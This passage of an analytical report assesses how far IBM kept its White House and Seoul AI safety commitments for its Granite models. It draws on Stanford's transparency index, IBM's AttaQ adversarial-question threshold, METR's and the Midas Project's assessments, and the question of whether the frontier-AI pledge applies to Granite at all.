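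The published results come from AttaQ, IBM's own set of adversarial questions. On a scale where higher is better, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in the seven categories, with its lowest score on leaking personal information and its highest on deception. The results that Wan and colleagues reproduce are for an 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0, although the index assessed Granite 3.3. Since AttaQ has no category for weapons or cyberattacks, IBM could get full marks for disclosing risks without filling the gap for which it had lost points in the earlier study.

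IBM earned four of five points for mitigations, the measures that reduce risks. It matched its safeguards to particular risks and was one of only three companies, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to report how well they worked. Elsewhere in the index, it earned a point for disclosing risk thresholds, which Wan and colleagues define as the levels at which a developer considers a risk unacceptable, moderately high or low enough for normal use. This definition does not require the thresholds to cover the severe risks that the Seoul pledge addresses.

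IBM lost five points, including two that no company earned. One of those two was for measuring how much a model's training data overlap with the questions used to test it, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. The other was for letting outsiders reproduce the tests of its safeguards. IBM lost the remaining three on the use of its models, their impact and its acceptable use policy. IBM and Writer both disclosed that, as suppliers to businesses, they lack important information about how people use their models.

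### Why disclosure is not the same as safety

A score of 95 means IBM gave satisfactory answers on 95 subjects. Many of these have little to do with the White House pledge. For instance, IBM earned a point for disclosing that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 cost about $10 million to build. Even on subjects related to risk, a company earns points for publishing its results, so IBM would have earned the same point if Granite had done badly on AttaQ.

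A company can also earn a point by disclosing that it does not do something. In the answers published by Stanford CRFM, IBM states that it does not collect prompts from watsonx, its AI platform, to train Granite. This earned IBM a point for transparency about the use of customer data, but the point shows only that IBM disclosed the policy.

The two studies rank the same companies very differently. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but scored only 35 in the transparency index, while IBM came seventh on the commitments and first in the index. OpenAI had published detailed tests for dangerous capabilities but almost nothing about its training data and computing power. IBM was very open about how it built its models but had published much less about severe risks.

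The index is therefore poor evidence that IBM kept its promise on red-teaming, but much better evidence on public reporting, because there IBM promised disclosure itself. IBM has done well on that commitment, except that it has published too little about the most dangerous things its models might be able to do.

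## Did IBM meet the Seoul commitments?

IBM did not keep the Seoul promise that was easiest to check, which was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. Its February 2025 statement and the guide it refers to at least partly address six of the pledge's eight numbered paragraphs. Neither document contains a risk threshold or a condition under which IBM would stop work on a model, so paragraphs II and IV are not addressed. IBM's best defence is that the pledge does not cover Granite because Granite is not frontier AI, but this section first assumes that the pledge applies.

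### The eight paragraphs

IBM disclosed more information after the February 2025 deadline, in its answers for Stanford's transparency index later that year. Stanford CRFM published the answers, which improve IBM's record on several paragraphs of the Seoul commitments.

IBM does much of the risk assessment that paragraph I of the Seoul commitments calls for. After 2 to 6 trillion tokens of training, it gives promising early versions of a model to employees for testing and early red-teaming. It then completes its evaluations and red-teaming in an internal testing period before launch. But the seven risks it says it tests for are the categories of AttaQ, its own set of adversarial questions, and they leave out weapons and cyberattacks. The sample answer that the Stanford researchers gave companies included bioweapons design and cybersecurity.

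The later answers make the most difference to Paragraph II, which covers thresholds. IBM disclosed that every model must score at least 0.8 on AttaQ, averaged across the seven risks. A lower score "would hold the release until safety can be improved". The Seoul pledge commits IBM to thresholds that someone can check, and this one qualifies because anyone can put the AttaQ questions to a Granite model. The seven scores IBM published for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 average about 0.85, so that model passed.

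However, a threshold for offensive or harmful answers does not set a limit on severe risk. A model could pass AttaQ comfortably and still help someone attack a power grid. The average can also hide a serious weakness, because a model that scored 0.9 on six risks and 0.2 on the seventh would still average 0.8. IBM does not say why it chose 0.8, whether it consulted anyone outside the company, or what situation it would find intolerable, all of which paragraph II covers.

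Paragraph III concerns the measures that keep risks within the thresholds. IBM uses supervised training, in which a model learns from example answers, to reduce all seven risks, but it does not measure how much this training helps. IBM says that a model cannot follow instructions before this training, so the usual tests do not suit it. The Stanford researchers accepted this explanation and gave IBM the point for reporting how well its safeguards work, so the point is not evidence that they work well. Paragraph III also mentions unreleased weights. IBM reports that it trains Granite on its own supercomputer with access controls and keeps the finished model in a restricted internal system until release.

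The AttaQ rule is also the closest IBM comes to meeting paragraph IV, the promise to halt. The rule applies before release, which is sensible because IBM cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. But it only delays a release. IBM does not promise to stop developing a model, and does not explain what would happen if its researchers could not raise the score.

IBM's record is strongest on paragraph V, which commits companies to continued investment and contributions to the science of AI risk. IBM has published several sets of red-teaming questions and supports research laboratories with MIT and the University of Notre Dame. About 26% of the team that builds Granite works under a director of model safety. But much of this work is about bias, data and harmful content, whereas paragraph V is meant to improve a company's ability to carry out the first four paragraphs, including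 setting thresholds.

The safety director is also relevant to paragraph VI, on internal accountability. Besides its AI Ethics Board, IBM has a named role responsible for safety, with staff. The director reports to the vice-president for AI models, who also oversees the director for strategy and sales. This arrangement is common, but it means the executive who hears the case for holding a release is also responsible for getting the model to market. IBM still does not disclose who makes the final decision.

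Paragraph VII requires public transparency about all of this. IBM has been very open about how it builds Granite, as its index score of 95 reflects, but it has not set severe-risk thresholds and so has none to disclose. The pledge allows companies to withhold sensitive details, but IBM has not said that it is withholding any.

Paragraph VIII only requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", and IBM's later answers mostly meet this requirement. In the guide, IBM had mentioned an unnamed testing company. It now names two. Robust Intelligence, a Cisco company, attacks the models with an automated tool, and HiddenLayer's staff red-team the Granite vision model by hand. IBM pays both companies and has no control over what they find, but they report to IBM and not to the public. Salesforce and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard have also tested models before release, and IBM can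 choose to keep those results unpublished. An outside auditor, Schellman, checked IBM's management of AI for the ISO 42001 certificate, but IBM had no severe-risk framework to audit. IBM does not mention any role for governments or civil society.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the best-known attempt to score all 16 signatories, on 19 February, nine days after the deadline. The non-profit found that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks the tracker's results down into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

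The tracker also graded the companies, giving Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. Even some of the better-known policies disappointed the reviewers, who thought every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Midas Project's announcement does not mention IBM, and the ITU's summary does not give IBM's grade or the reasons for it. A secondary listing of the tracker's results marks IBM's commitment as "Unfulfilled". This is consistent with a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, which shows that ten of the original 16 signatories have since published a safety framework. The other six are IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If these six companies make up the tracker's lowest group, IBM probably received an F, but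 this is an inference from the numbers.

### How METR classes IBM

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what companies have published, places IBM between those that published a framework and those that published nothing. METR writes in a separate note that IBM summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". The same note includes Samsung, which published a framework about AI that runs on its devices. Mistral AI and five others are listed only as not having published a framework.

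METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) also compares the frameworks in detail. It covers ten of the original signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. METR mentioned IBM and Samsung only in a footnote, as companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul pledge, and did not include either document in its analysis. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies.

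METR looked for nine elements in each framework. It did not score IBM on them, so the entries for IBM in this table compare METR's definitions with IBM's statement, guide and later answers to Stanford.

| Element | Companies with it, of 12 (December 2025) | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | No |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Partly: access controls until release |
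| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Partly: safety training and Granite Guardian, but not aimed at severe risks |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Partly: the AttaQ rule, for ordinary harms |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Yes: during training and before release |
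| Accountability | 12 | Partly: Ethics Board, outside testers and an outside audit, but no clear decision-maker |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | Partly: a general promise to keep improving |

IBM's documents have a serious gap on severe risks for every element except the last three. But the table also shows that METR did not set a very high bar. Cohere, which like IBM sells AI to businesses, is on METR's list with only four of the nine elements. Its framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything, and it concentrates on risks to business customers, such as malware and insecure code. Taken together, IBM's documents are not obviously weaker than Cohere's framework.

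The main difference is that Cohere wrote a document to serve as its framework, while IBM described practices it already had and referred readers to a guide written for another purpose. Some of the most relevant information about IBM, including the AttaQ rule, also came out only after the deadline and in answers to someone else's questions. METR's classification therefore fairly describes what IBM published, but it doesn't prove that IBM handles risk worse than every company on the list.

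SaferAI, another non-profit, graded twelve frameworks in December 2025. IBM had no framework to grade, so it received no score, which is not the same as a zero. Readers therefore cannot use the study to compare IBM with its competitors.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will keep its commitments. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. IBM never published such a commitment. Because the other four companies had, outsiders could compare the old text with the new and object to the changes.

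### Does the pledge apply to Granite at all?

The best case for IBM is that it did not need a framework of this kind. The argument goes as follows.

1. The Seoul pledge concerns only frontier AI.
2. Granite models are far below the frontier.
3. IBM therefore has no model to which thresholds for severe risk could apply.

AGORA's copy of the text supports the claim about scope. Even the promise to publish a framework is described as a way for companies to demonstrate that they have developed "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, so a company with no such models could argue that it has nothing to demonstrate.

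There is also good evidence that Granite is well below the frontier. When IBM launched Granite 4.0 in October 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) described the first releases as four small models and IBM's generative AI work as somewhat "under the radar". The largest model in the current 4.2 generation has 30 billion parameters, and IBM calls the models "lightweight". IBM estimates that developing the entire Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.3 × 10^24 computing operations. That is about half the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a single model poses systemic risk.

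Size and computing power are only rough guides, because the Seoul definition depends on what a model can do. IBM's own test results also suggest that Granite is not at the frontier. In its answers to Stanford, IBM reported a score of 8.12% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. An independent ranking of the newest Granite models against the leading ones would be better evidence, but it would be very surprising if one put Granite at the frontier.

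The inference that IBM has nothing to apply a threshold to because its models are not at the frontier is weak. The harm a model could do depends on its own abilities, not on how it compares with its competitors. According to METR, OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from 2024, could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. As small models improve, a future Granite model could reach that level and still be far behind the leaders. The pledge might not cover it, but the risk would be real, and anyone could download the weights. A threshold is useful because a company sets it before a model reaches it. Paragraph II also asks companies to monitor how close their models are to a threshold, which they can only do if they have chosen a threshold and a test.

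IBM also signed without any public reservation. The announcement lists it beside Google and OpenAI, with no note that the pledge would apply only if IBM built a larger model. If the promise to publish a framework bound only companies with frontier models, IBM committed to almost nothing when it signed, and the governments that announced the pledge gave the public no hint of that.

Complying would have taken little work. By February 2025, IBM could have published a few pages giving its conclusion that no Granite model came near a severe-risk threshold, the tests that supported this conclusion, and the results that would change it. Other organisations had shown how a developer might plan ahead. Magic, which makes coding models, committed to developing tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed a frontier model. METR has also written an illustrative example called *AI Safety Framework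 for Pre-Frontier AI*.

The defence is therefore a reasonable answer to the charge that IBM broke its promise to halt dangerous work, since there is no sign that any Granite model has been dangerous enough to trigger that promise. It is a much weaker excuse for missing the February deadline, because IBM could be expected to say publicly that it thought the promise did not apply to it.

IBM has not made that argument in its statement, its guide or its answers to Stanford. Its announcement of Granite 3.0, which DC Post MEA reposted, gave the argument some support by contrasting the cost of IBM's small models with that of "large frontier models". But in the February 2025 statement, IBM presented its work as aligned with the pledge's core objectives and described its guide as covering choices faced by "advanced model developers". The Stanford index then gave IBM an easy opportunity to argue that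 thresholds were unnecessary, because a company could earn the point on risk thresholds by disclosing that it used none, but IBM gave its AttaQ threshold.
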